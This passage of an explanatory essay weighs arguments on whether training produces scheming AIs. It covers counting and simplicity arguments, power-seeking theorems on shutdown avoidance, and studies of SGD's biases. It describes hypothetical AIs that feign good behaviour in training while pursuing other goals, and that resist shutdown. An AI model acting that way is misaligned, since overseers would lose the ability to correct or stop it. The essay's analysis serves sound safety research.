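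So the parody refutes only one way of counting. Hubinger still needs to produce a count that favors schemers in real neural networks, and he hasn't done so. Belrose objected that results about idealized programs needn't carry over to SGD, and suggested the existing mathematics of very wide networks as a more realistic basis. Hubinger replied that he likes this sort of counting argument, but that it is hard to draw conclusions about anything like deception from such low-level properties. Belrose said she had not seen such an argument anywhere and told him to make one. Hubinger also granted that he has no airtight argument that deception is likely.

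Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made the case for schemers more directly in a later comment on the essay. He calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". The list of goals that begins with aardvarks and abacuses is much longer than the list containing only helpfulness. Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", because it leaves the goal to be whatever happens to be in memory. If it takes g bits to specify the intended goal, and c extra bits to build the reasoning that makes an AI with some other goal behave well in training, then

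schemers : AIs with the intended goal = 2^(g − c) : 1

The odds are about a million to one in favor of schemers if g is 30 and c is 10, and about a million to one against them if the two values are swapped. Nobody has measured either number, but Byrnes argues that c is small for the AIs that people worry about, since anyone discussing a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive. Carlsmith thinks that g may be small as well, because a capable AI already has a concept of helpfulness and its goal only needs to refer to that concept.

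The best reply to the parody is Byrnes's other point, that a scheming AI fits all the training data whatever its goal is. More addition problems would expose a network that had memorized the first 992, and moving the coin exposed the agent that only went right. But a schemer would fetch the coin wherever the developers put it. The likelihood ratio between "schemer" and "AI with the intended goal" stays at 1 however many times they move it, so experience with overfitting is a poor guide here. One reader who had given the essay a grudging +9 in a forum review cut the score to +1 after reading Byrnes's point.

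Byrnes acknowledges some limits to this point. The CoinRun agents were far from capable of scheming, and he isn't sure that scheming is a good way to think about the best language models either. He agrees that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if such scheming isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons. He also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against deception, though perhaps only slightly.

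The order of events also limits the counting argument. An AI can't scheme until it understands that it is in training. Before then, as Carlsmith notes, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. By the time an AI is first able to scheme, training has therefore been selecting among its goals for a long time, so counting all possible goals gives little evidence about which ones it has.

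### How much weight does ignorance deserve?

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails along with the strict one, because there were also "lots of ways" for a network to overfit, and anyone who gave overfitting substantial weight was wrong.

Carlsmith replies that a prediction can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. Before seeing any evidence about SGD, he would have given overfitting a substantial probability. He returns to the example of Bob, whose city also has 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Bob turns out to have gone golfing. Someone who had guessed the movies would be wrong, but Carlsmith doesn't think they should now become confident that Bob avoided the Chinese restaurants.

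He says that to get from the success of deep learning to a low probability of scheming, Belrose and Pope need to name a property that SGD favors, that generalizing networks have, and that schemers lack. Behaving the same way on new data as in training doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues one goal throughout. Simplicity might, but some people think it favors schemers. His objection seems right, so the parody is good evidence that SGD has strong biases, but not evidence about whether those biases favor schemers.

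Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer, most people would put the chance that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass at about 1 in 1,000, even though no one designed the town to work like a fair die. Belrose answered that a detective would do better to use whatever is known about the suspects. She added that where equal weights are sensible, it is because a detective cares about individual people, which makes people the natural units to count. Goals have no such natural units. Her answer explains why goals are harder to count than suspects, but it doesn't provide a probability for someone who knows little about how SGD treats schemers.

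### From 25% to 0.1%

Belrose and Pope end by giving the spontaneous emergence of scheming a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less". A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 3. To move from his figure to 0.1%, someone would need evidence that is 333 times as probable if training doesn't produce schemers as it is if training does.

Rejecting the counting argument doesn't by itself justify a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. It only removes whatever the argument had contributed. If Carlsmith would have said 5% without any counting, he should say 5% after giving it up. Belrose and Pope also can't rely on a rule that hypotheses without good arguments start at 0.1%, because that rule would be another prior, and they don't defend it.

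They do offer some evidence against scheming, though only briefly:

- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires.
- Networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically on a subtle cue.
- Parts of the brain that learn in a comparable way, such as the language areas, don't scheme.

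If these were independent and each contributed a factor of seven, together they would be just enough (7 × 7 × 7 = 343). Those assumptions seem generous. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a long chain even if the network is shallow. Any useful assistant also has to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle cue, such as the word "not" in an instruction. And the language areas of the brain are only part of an agent with goals, and people as a whole do scheme.

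The two figures may differ partly because they are probabilities of different things. Carlsmith's 25% is conditional on the AI pursuing goals coherently and understanding its situation. If Belrose and Pope thought training had only a 0.4% chance of producing such an AI, they could accept his 25% and still arrive at 0.1%. They don't claim the chance is that low, and it would be a bold forecast.

Matthew Barnett agrees that both counting arguments are weak, but he rejected the 0.1% figure in a comment. He thinks it is too early to be so confident about the insides of future AIs, and that the essay rebuts only one argument for scheming. He suggested that training might reward AIs that deceive people because developers make mistakes. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal of how it would happen. Carlsmith pointed out that the essay leaves out two of his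 arguments, both about the path SGD takes, although he grants that the large number of schemer-like goals plays some role in those too.

### Greenland on the map

An essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026 makes a more general objection to counting. It uses Bertrand's chords to argue that "random" means nothing until someone specifies the sampling method. It compares describing a future AI, which will be a complicated object, by its goal alone to projecting the globe onto a flat map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the share of possible minds that look friendly also depends on the projection. On this view, people who argue about that share are often disagreeing about how to describe the minds.

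A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level. Minds that value human happiness take up a tiny share of the space of possible minds under nearly every way of laying it out. To make friendly minds common, someone would have to build a lot of specific information into the layout. The commenter suggested considering every possible setting of an enormous language model's parameters. Some fraction of the settings would be superintelligent, and hardly any of those would be friendly.

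The author answered that "nearly all layouts" is also a count and has the same weakness as before. The author also offered a comparison with biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would grow into something at least as clever as a mouse, the author guesses that hardly any would produce legs and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet legs are common among clever animals because evolution selected for them.

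Friendliness takes specific information, as the commenter says, and there is no reason to expect a layout that never mentions people to supply it. But training supplies a lot of specific information about people. Settings that write good English are also rare, and SGD finds them, so rarity alone wouldn't keep it from finding friendly settings. SGD could still fail to find them because, as Byrnes argues, a schemer scores just as well.

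Both sides of this exchange conceded a good deal. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, and disagrees with Belrose and Pope on that point. In an example the commenter made up for illustration, a random superintelligent network has a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Building it from a pre-trained model raises the chance to about 20%, and post-training raises it to about 50%. The optimist in the same comment starts at 50% and ends at 99%. The commenter thinks almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the starting number.

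## Theorems that count reward functions

The counting arguments so far needed someone to decide how to weight the goals. Before Alex Turner criticized Bensinger's argument, he worked on a result that seems to avoid this. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) proves theorems that hold for any prior over an agent's goals. It shows that in many environments, most goals make it best for the agent to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

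The theorems concern a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, which determines, perhaps with some randomness, the next state. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, where each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1.

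In these theorems, the reward function R is the agent's goal. In CoinRun, the agent's goal differed from the reward function used in training, so anyone who applies the theorems to a trained system has to read R as whatever the system ended up pursuing.

### Six ways to hand out three rewards

Suppose an AI stands at a fork. On the left is shutdown, a state it can never leave. On the right is a room with two states, A and B, and the AI can go to either one and stay there for good. It cares only about the long run, so it heads for whichever of the three end states has the highest reward. There are six ways to give them rewards of 3, 2 and 1:

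| Shutdown | A | B | Best state is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | the room |

The room is best in four of the six assignments because it has two of the three outcomes that could be assigned the 3. The general proof pairs each assignment that makes shutdown best with one that makes A best, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and A. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so the room must be best at least as often as shutdown. Here it is best more often because B is also available.

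Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same numbers but changes which states get them, and each permutation has one vote. The voters can also be whole priors. If D is any probability distribution over reward functions, its permutations are the same distribution with the states relabeled. For two quantities f and g that depend on D,

f ≥most g means that, for every D, at least as many permutations of D give f > g as give f < g.

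This definition permits ties, so "most" is a little weaker than in ordinary English.

They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the largest discounted total reward that an agent with reward function R can get starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. If the six assignments are equally likely, shutdown has a power of 2, the average of 3, 2 and 1. The entrance to the room has a power of 8/3, because the better of A and B is worth 3 in four assignments and 2 in the other two.

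The main results, slightly simplified, are:

- POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) if the options at s include a copy of the options at s′. States with more options have more power.
- P(action a is optimal) ≥most P(action a′ is optimal) if the options after a include a copy of the options after a′, and the agent can't reach either set in some other way. Keeping options open tends to be optimal.

A "copy" is the same set of options with some pairs of states swapped, as A can stand in for shutdown above. The results are separate, and power isn't always worth having. In one environment in the paper's appendix, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

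The paper applies a related result, for agents that maximize their average reward, to the video game Pac-Man. A player next to a ghost can die at once, which leads to a single "game over" state, or stay alive and still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions on Pac-Man's states therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorems to agents that aren't optimal. The agents only need to be retargetable, which means roughly that moving the rewards around would change their choices. Turner and Tadepalli also proved that at least three quarters of the permutations of any reward function favor avoiding shutdown in the earlier paper's toy world, up from the half that the first proof guaranteed.

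### Most versions of whose prior?

The theorems hold for every prior, but a person can still have good reason to expect a particular AI to accept shutdown. Suppose an engineer has trained the AI at the fork to accept shutdown. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it values shutdown most, and a 5% chance each for A and B. Relabeling the states gives two more priors, one with 90% on A and one with 90% on B. Under two of the three priors, the AI would probably choose the room, as the theorem guarantees. The engineer should still expect the AI to choose shutdown with a probability of 90%, because she doesn't hold the other two priors.

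Turning the vote into a probability of 2/3 requires treating the permutations as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. Turner and colleagues note that counting permutations equally is a choice, and that some may be more likely in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

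Turner (2022) was less careful in the abstract of his thesis, where he wrote that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most agent goals conflict with ours. Going from "most" to "probably" requires a prior over goals, which the theorems don't supply.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the much stronger claim that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, partly because avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but they don't prove it. In their sense, an agent has power if it is in a good position to achieve its goals, even a benign goal such as saving the whales.

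Thorstad also separates finding something useful from being willing to do anything to get it. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

Thorstad seems right that the theorems don't show that AIs would disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would still matter, because developers would try to shut an AI down if it went wrong in some other way. Thorstad accepts that this is important to the wider argument, but he thinks someone first has to show that AIs would pursue enough power to disempower humanity.

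His next objection uses the theorems' method of counting. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The AI can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has four states, the fork now leads to six end states. There are 720 ways to assign six different rewards to them, and in 480 of these, or two thirds, the highest reward is in Dreamland. In those cases, the AI gets the most reward by giving up all influence over the outside world.

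If AIs would behave this way, we could easily avert the danger by offering them a Dreamland. If a sophisticated AI would instead see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior. If all four Dreamland states must have the same reward, there are only three separate things to value, and Dreamland is best in a third of the assignments, just as shutdown was. Only the assumption about which differences the AI cares about has changed. This is the same problem as splitting "go right" into three goals, except that it applies to the list of outcomes instead of the list of goals.

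A defender could answer that an AI can also count sheep if it stays in the outside world. Its options outside would then include a copy of Dreamland and much more, so the theorem would again favor staying out. This somewhat weakens the easy fix, but the defender still has to say which differences between outcomes an AI would care about, and that is an assumption about its goals.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't infer which values an agent is likely to have from facts about permuted values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to becoming one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most permutations would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of an AI that can learn about morality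 and has reasonably good training data.

The example shows that some permutations can be far less likely than others, but not whether training makes the dangerous ones unlikely. Some unintended goals are very easy to learn, as the CoinRun agent shows.

### What random desires predict

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he supposes that the desires of an imaginary superintelligence called Sia are drawn at random, and works out what she would do. In his draw, every way the world could go has the same expected value for Sia. She is as likely to value an outcome a given amount above that level as the same amount below it, and how much she values one outcome is independent of how much she values the others.

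In a one-off choice between two options, this predicts nothing at all, since Sia is exactly as likely to prefer either one. With more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. Sia leans toward options that leave less to chance, toward keeping the desires she has, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or improving her own intelligence. (Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the second bias. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

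The bias toward more choices is close to Turner's result. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. Nine of the ten prizes require her to wait on the first day, so if all ten are equally likely to be her favorite, there is a 90% chance that she waits.

But this isn't a bias toward staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if she picks a whole plan in advance, she will probably play.

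Gallow also allows Sia to care about what she does along the way, not just where she ends up. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms. At the fork above, only the end states mattered. Results like Turner's depend on what is counted as part of an outcome.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He also gives agents random goals, and considers cases where the more powerful position offers everything the weaker one does and something extra. An agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. If the extra power would improve the agent's prospects whatever its goal, the agent will choose it with probability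 1, and will even take a small risk to get it.

In real choices, though, an agent nearly always gives up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that in many such cases nobody can rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. He expects his results to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and few people would say that today's systems do.

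### Goals that fit the training data

Nothing so far has involved training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to include it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behavior in every state it visited during training is optimal for that goal. Compatibility doesn't depend on the rewards in states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards turns one compatible goal into another.

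Suppose the trained agent reaches a new state, where it can shut down or go on to n other states that it could keep returning to. The pairing argument still applies, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. With n = 2 this is the 4 in 6 from the example, and with n = 99 it is 99%. More good behavior in familiar situations wouldn't lower these figures, because it doesn't determine the rewards in the new situation.

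Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they need, including that the agent learns a goal at all, gives enough weight to the future, and can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They also assume that training picks one of the compatible goals uniformly at random. This is a prior over goals, and it turns a share of goals into a probability.

CoinRun, which they use as an illustration, is evidence against the assumption that the trained agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the goals compatible with training. They mention two types of compatible goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Their definition allows vastly more, because the reward could be anywhere in levels where the coin had been moved, which the agent had never seen. An agent with a uniformly drawn goal should have headed for arbitrary places in those levels. The real agents instead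 consistently ran right or sought coins, depending on their training levels. Networks generalize from familiar states to new ones that resemble them, so the rewards in new states aren't free to vary independently.

This doesn't make shutdown likely, because an agent that learned "keep going" in training could carry that over too and resist shutdown at a rate far above n/(n + 1). The bias could go in either direction, and we can't tell which by counting permutations.

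Turner now harshly criticizes how people use such results. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites his two papers on power-seeking as examples. He regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the theorems. He still worries about people turning AIs into agents and setting them to work on large projects, but he doesn't think counting goals shows what ordinary training will produce.

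None of these critics has found a mistake in the proofs. The theorems are useful because they show that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct, or anything else borrowed from human psychology, to resist shutdown if it plans well and has a goal that it can achieve better by continuing to run. How often training produces such a goal depends on the data and on what SGD favors, and the theorems leave out both.

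## Whether simplicity can serve as a neutral prior

All the arguments so far required someone to assign weights to goals, plans or networks, and equal weights gave answers that depended on how people drew up the list. Simplicity seems like a better basis. Scientists routinely prefer simple theories, and algorithmic information theory defines simplicity precisely enough to yield a prior over everything a computer could produce. If both sides had to accept that prior, they could estimate the weights instead of arguing about them.

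### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer once it has the right program, and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is

K_U(x) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x

A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The shortest program that prints a million coin flips almost certainly has to store them all, so their complexity is about a million bits.

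In 1964 Ray Solomonoff asked, in effect, what U would print if its program came from coin flips. Any particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^-L, and his prior for x adds up the chances of all the programs that print it:

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^-L over the programs that make U print x, whatever they print afterwards

Suppose a sequence begins 010101 and only two programs print that beginning. One takes 12 bits and repeats 01 forever. The other takes 20 bits and prints only 1s after that. The odds that the next bit is 0 are 2^-12 to 2^-20, or 256 to 1. To apply this to an AI's goals, someone would write each goal as a program and weight it by its length in the same way.

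The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that Solomonoff's method is appealing because it eventually predicts well on any pattern a computer could generate. It does this by giving some weight to every way a computer could generate the data.

No computer can run Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a program could learn every computable pattern, a second program could run it and always output whichever next bit it assigned the lower probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the first program would never learn to predict it, so no such program exists. People therefore have to approximate the Solomonoff probability of a goal, and Sterkenburg points out that any prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation for some choice of the universal machine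 U.

### A constant that doesn't wash out

The definitions depend on U, and the usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that computer V can run an interpreter for computer U, so any program for U also works on V with the interpreter in front of it, and vice versa. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it doesn't depend on x. If c is 1,000 bits and x has a complexity of a billion bits, changing the computer changes the complexity by at most one part in a million.

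The theorem is much less reassuring for comparing two particular goals. Suppose that on U one goal takes 5,000 bits and another takes 5,010, so the first is about 1,000 times as likely. With the same c, the theorem allows the first to take 6,000 bits on V and the second 4,010. The odds would then be 2^1,990 to 1 in favor of the second.

If people may choose the computers after they know which string they care about, the difference can be "literally anything", as Sterkenburg puts it. For example, a computer could print your favorite goal whenever its program starts with 0, and otherwise drop the first bit and run the rest as U would. This computer is still universal, and everything else needs at most one more bit than on U, but your favorite goal now has a probability of at least 1/2. A change of language can therefore reverse the odds despite the invariance theorem, as happened with the two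 plans in the discussion of Bensinger's argument.

Evidence usually corrects for a bad choice of computer. As a sequence gets longer, the wrong programs make false predictions and are ruled out, whatever weight they started with. But more training of the same kind doesn't change the odds between two goals that both fit all the training data. The constant therefore matters more in the dispute about AI goals than in the problems Solomonoff's method was meant for.

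### Does simplicity do any work?

The first of Sterkenburg's two deeper objections is that choosing a universal computer is the same as choosing a prior. Another way to build a universal predictor is to list all the ways of generating data that the theory covers, give each one any positive weight that a computer can calculate, and average their predictions using those weights. This method produces exactly the same set of priors as choosing a computer does. So people on either side of a dispute over whether human-like goals are likely can find a universal computer whose prior favors their view.

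His second objection is that the proof of the method's success doesn't support Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The proof that the method learns every computable pattern requires only that each pattern has some positive weight, a property known as universal dominance. (A low weight causes extra errors at the start, but only a limited number.) The proof holds whether or not the shorter of two programs has the larger weight.

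One could also make any prior look like a preference for simplicity by assigning each hypothesis a code word of length log2(1/p), where p is its probability, so that more probable hypotheses get shorter code words. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". In this sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because it is more probable. Someone who argues that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers are simple therefore needs a measure of simplicity that isn't derived from the prior, or the argument is circular.

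### A defense based on what people can reach

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) accepts that any prior can pass for a simplicity bias but still defends a version of Solomonoff's method. Its argument starts from how little anyone can learn without a bias.

Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and we know only that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. What does it do to 0? Most people would guess 0, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the numbers wrapping round after 18, also fits the examples and turns 0 into 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit (about 288 quintillion), and they split equally among the 19 possible answers. Someone who gives every function equal weight therefore learns nothing about 0 from the examples. They can't use experience with earlier functions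 to decide which ones to favour, because working out which kinds of function tend to come up is another problem of the same type.

They favor whatever is accessible from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the reasoner already has. Formally, U can consult extra data q, such as a copy of the internet, and a program counts as short if it is short when it can use q. For example, *Hamlet* is a long string when written out in full, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy.

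They then prove a bound on how much better any rival predictor could do:

extra loss compared with a rival ≤ what the rival's code knows about the data that q doesn't contain + a constant

A predictor's loss is the sum of log(1/p) over its predictions, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. So a rival predictor can do much better only if someone built part of the answer into it.

This does make the choice of language less arbitrary. Two researchers who can read the same papers have nearly the same q, which contains every published programming language. Specifying an interpreter now takes only enough bits to give its address, rather than thousands.

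But even an address can be too long, since one that takes 20 bits can shift the odds between two goals by a factor of about a million. The theorem is useful for long series of predictions, where a loss of 20 bits hardly matters. What goal a future AI will have is closer to a single question. A predictor could give the true answer a probability of one in a million, lose about 20 bits, and still satisfy a bound with a constant of that size.

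People also have to agree on what background information to use when measuring simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that for an untrained network, this information, q, might consist of common building blocks of computation, while for a pre-trained model it might include the training data. Human motives can be described briefly using a store of human writing, which favors the view that AIs will be human-like. But the goals of making paperclips and dominating the world can be described briefly too. Ana sets her prior before pre-training and Ben sets his after, so they would use different background information, and the theory doesn't determine which to use.

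### What networks find, with and without training

A simplicity prior concerns how a forecaster should weight hypotheses. But an AI's goals depend on which solutions training favors, which researchers can measure. Carlsmith notes that the hypothesis "SGD selects a schemer" could be simple even if the schemer itself is not a simple program.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran the best-known comparison of SGD with random sampling. They trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits until it classified every one correctly as odd or even, then had it label 100 new images. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label the new images, all compatible with a perfect training score. They did this from a million random starting points and recorded the labeling each run produced.

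They then estimated what would happen if they set all the parameters at random, over and over, and kept only the networks that got every training image right. Doing this literally would take far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of how very wide random networks behave.

The two methods mostly found the same labelings. The 913 labelings that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few dozen of the 10^30 possible labelings accounted for 90% of each method's results. On average, SGD mislabeled 1.88% of the new images and random sampling mislabeled 1.61%. Most of the bias toward good solutions therefore seems to be in the network before training begins. The match held fairly well for other network designs, other versions of SGD and other data, including movie reviews.

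This agreement is impressive given how many labelings there were, but the two probabilities for a single labeling could still differ by nearly a factor of ten. In the dispute about scheming, a factor of ten separates Carlsmith's 25% from about 3%.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias toward simple functions on a problem small enough to analyze closely. Their network takes seven bits as input and gives one bit as output, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38). Each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and they measured its complexity K by how far a standard compression method could shorten the string. When they set the network's parameters at random 100 million times, the probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^-K.

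The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel:

P(complexity K) ≈ 2^K functions × 2^-K for each = about the same for every K

A random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one, whereas a function picked at random from the full list would almost certainly be complicated.

Drawing the parameters from a distribution eight times as wide weakened the bias toward simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to make up for how rare simple functions are. After training on half of the inputs, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the other half than the original networks when the function they had to learn was simple. Both kinds did badly when it was very complicated.

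The result matters for counting arguments. If the probability of a function fell as 2^(-0.9K) instead of 2^-K, the functions with K = 120 would have about 1,000 times the total weight of those with K = 20. So someone who wants to dismiss the huge number of bad goals because networks are biased toward simple solutions needs to know whether that bias is strong enough to outweigh the number.

Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns with images of digits and everyday objects, though these problems were too big for the full calculation. They also think that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds to this simplicity bias. Sterkenburg calls their finding interesting but objects to treating it as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior, because the network's bias resembles one compression method and nothing singles that method out as the universal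 measure of simplicity.

### Networks that fail on purpose

Maybe SGD finds good solutions because there are no bad ones nearby. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland tested this by looking for bad ones. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained networks to do two things at once, which were to answer correctly on the training set and to answer incorrectly on a second set of examples:

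total loss = (1 − β) × penalty for wrong answers on the training set + β × penalty for right answers on the second set

An ordinary network and a "poisoned" one, with the same design and starting parameters, both scored 100% on a training set of house-number photographs. On new photographs, the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. In a simpler problem with two classes of points, the researchers found poisoned solutions close to every stage of SGD's path that they checked. These solutions scored under 53% on new points, where guessing gives 50%, while SGD's own solution scored 98.5%.

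Their explanation is that good solutions occupy far more volume in parameter space than bad ones. The parameters around a good solution can change quite a lot before the network starts making mistakes on the training set. Around a bad one, small changes are enough to cause mistakes, because the boundaries between the network's answers run very close to the training examples. The difference in width looks modest in pictures, but networks have a great many parameters, and one of theirs had 269,722. With that many dimensions, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has more than 10^1,165 times the volume, so a search that starts at random is far more likely to end up there.

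*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes this as a plausible explanation and reports measurements showing that poisoned solutions occupy much less volume. It also cautions that a kind of solution can be likely even if each example of it has a small volume, provided there are enough examples.

The experiment shows that SGD can reliably avoid bad solutions that are both plentiful and nearby, but it is weaker evidence that SGD would avoid schemers. A poisoned network is fragile because it has to answer correctly on one example and wrongly on another just like it. A schemer answers both correctly for as long as it thinks it should, so there is no obvious reason for it to be fragile in this way.

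### Why would a simple solution be a good one?

The experiments suggest that networks have some sort of bias toward simplicity, but they don't explain why this bias leads to correct answers on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the explanation is missing this step.

An older theory of learning links success to the simplicity of the whole class of models that a method can choose from. A class is simple in this sense if it isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. If a class is simple, theorems guarantee that a model's score on a large enough training set will be close to its score on new data. The individual models don't have to be simple, so a small class made up entirely of complicated models gets the same guarantee. The class of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, but is so flexible that the guarantee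 fails.

Modern networks don't qualify for the guarantee, because they can fit even randomly labeled images almost perfectly. The newer explanation for why they do well on new data is that SGD picks a simple model from among all those that fit. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to its success on new data. A single model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues suspect that calling SGD's bias "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like scientific good sense.

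A bias toward simplicity might help a network recognize house numbers because the world is simple, or because people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. We can't infer much about goals from either explanation. As Carlsmith remarks in a footnote, there is a true answer to what number is on a house, but (unless moral realism is true) there is no "true goal" for a simplicity bias to help the network find. SGD might still be biased toward simple goals, but its success on other problems wouldn't show that those goals are the intended ones.

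### The simplicity argument for scheming

Carlsmith considers an argument that applies simplicity to goals. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so training with SGD could produce the simplest of them. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a more specific goal, which will probably be more complicated. If SGD favors simple solutions, this is a reason to expect schemers.

Carlsmith separates two measures of simplicity. Hubinger's is the length of the program someone would get by rewriting what the network does in a language such as Python, so it still depends on which language is chosen. Carlsmith prefers to count how many of the network's parameters a goal takes up. SGD could plausibly favor goals that take up fewer, because the remaining parameters can do other work that improves the score.

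He then makes two rough estimates of how much a schemer would save:

- Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, so leaving one out saves about a millionth of the model.
- A schemer can't really leave these concepts out, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to fake it. The goal only needs to point to a concept that the model already has. If there are 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the most a simpler goal could save is about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

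Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably do have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. He also doubts a strong version of the argument, which predicts that if SGD searched for the simplest long-term goal, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, simply because hydrogen was easy to specify. He expects any goal to be more closely related to the training. But if concepts that come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, that also favors the goal the developers intended.

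In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope answer with another parody, in which a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting. A network that overfits can do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same answer, whereas one that generalizes has to do something complicated. The parody isn't very convincing, because the overfitting network also has to store the training answers it memorized, which takes many bits, as in the addition example.

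Their better point is that networks prefer a specific kind of simplicity, namely low-frequency functions, whose output doesn't change sharply. They count this bias as evidence against scheming.

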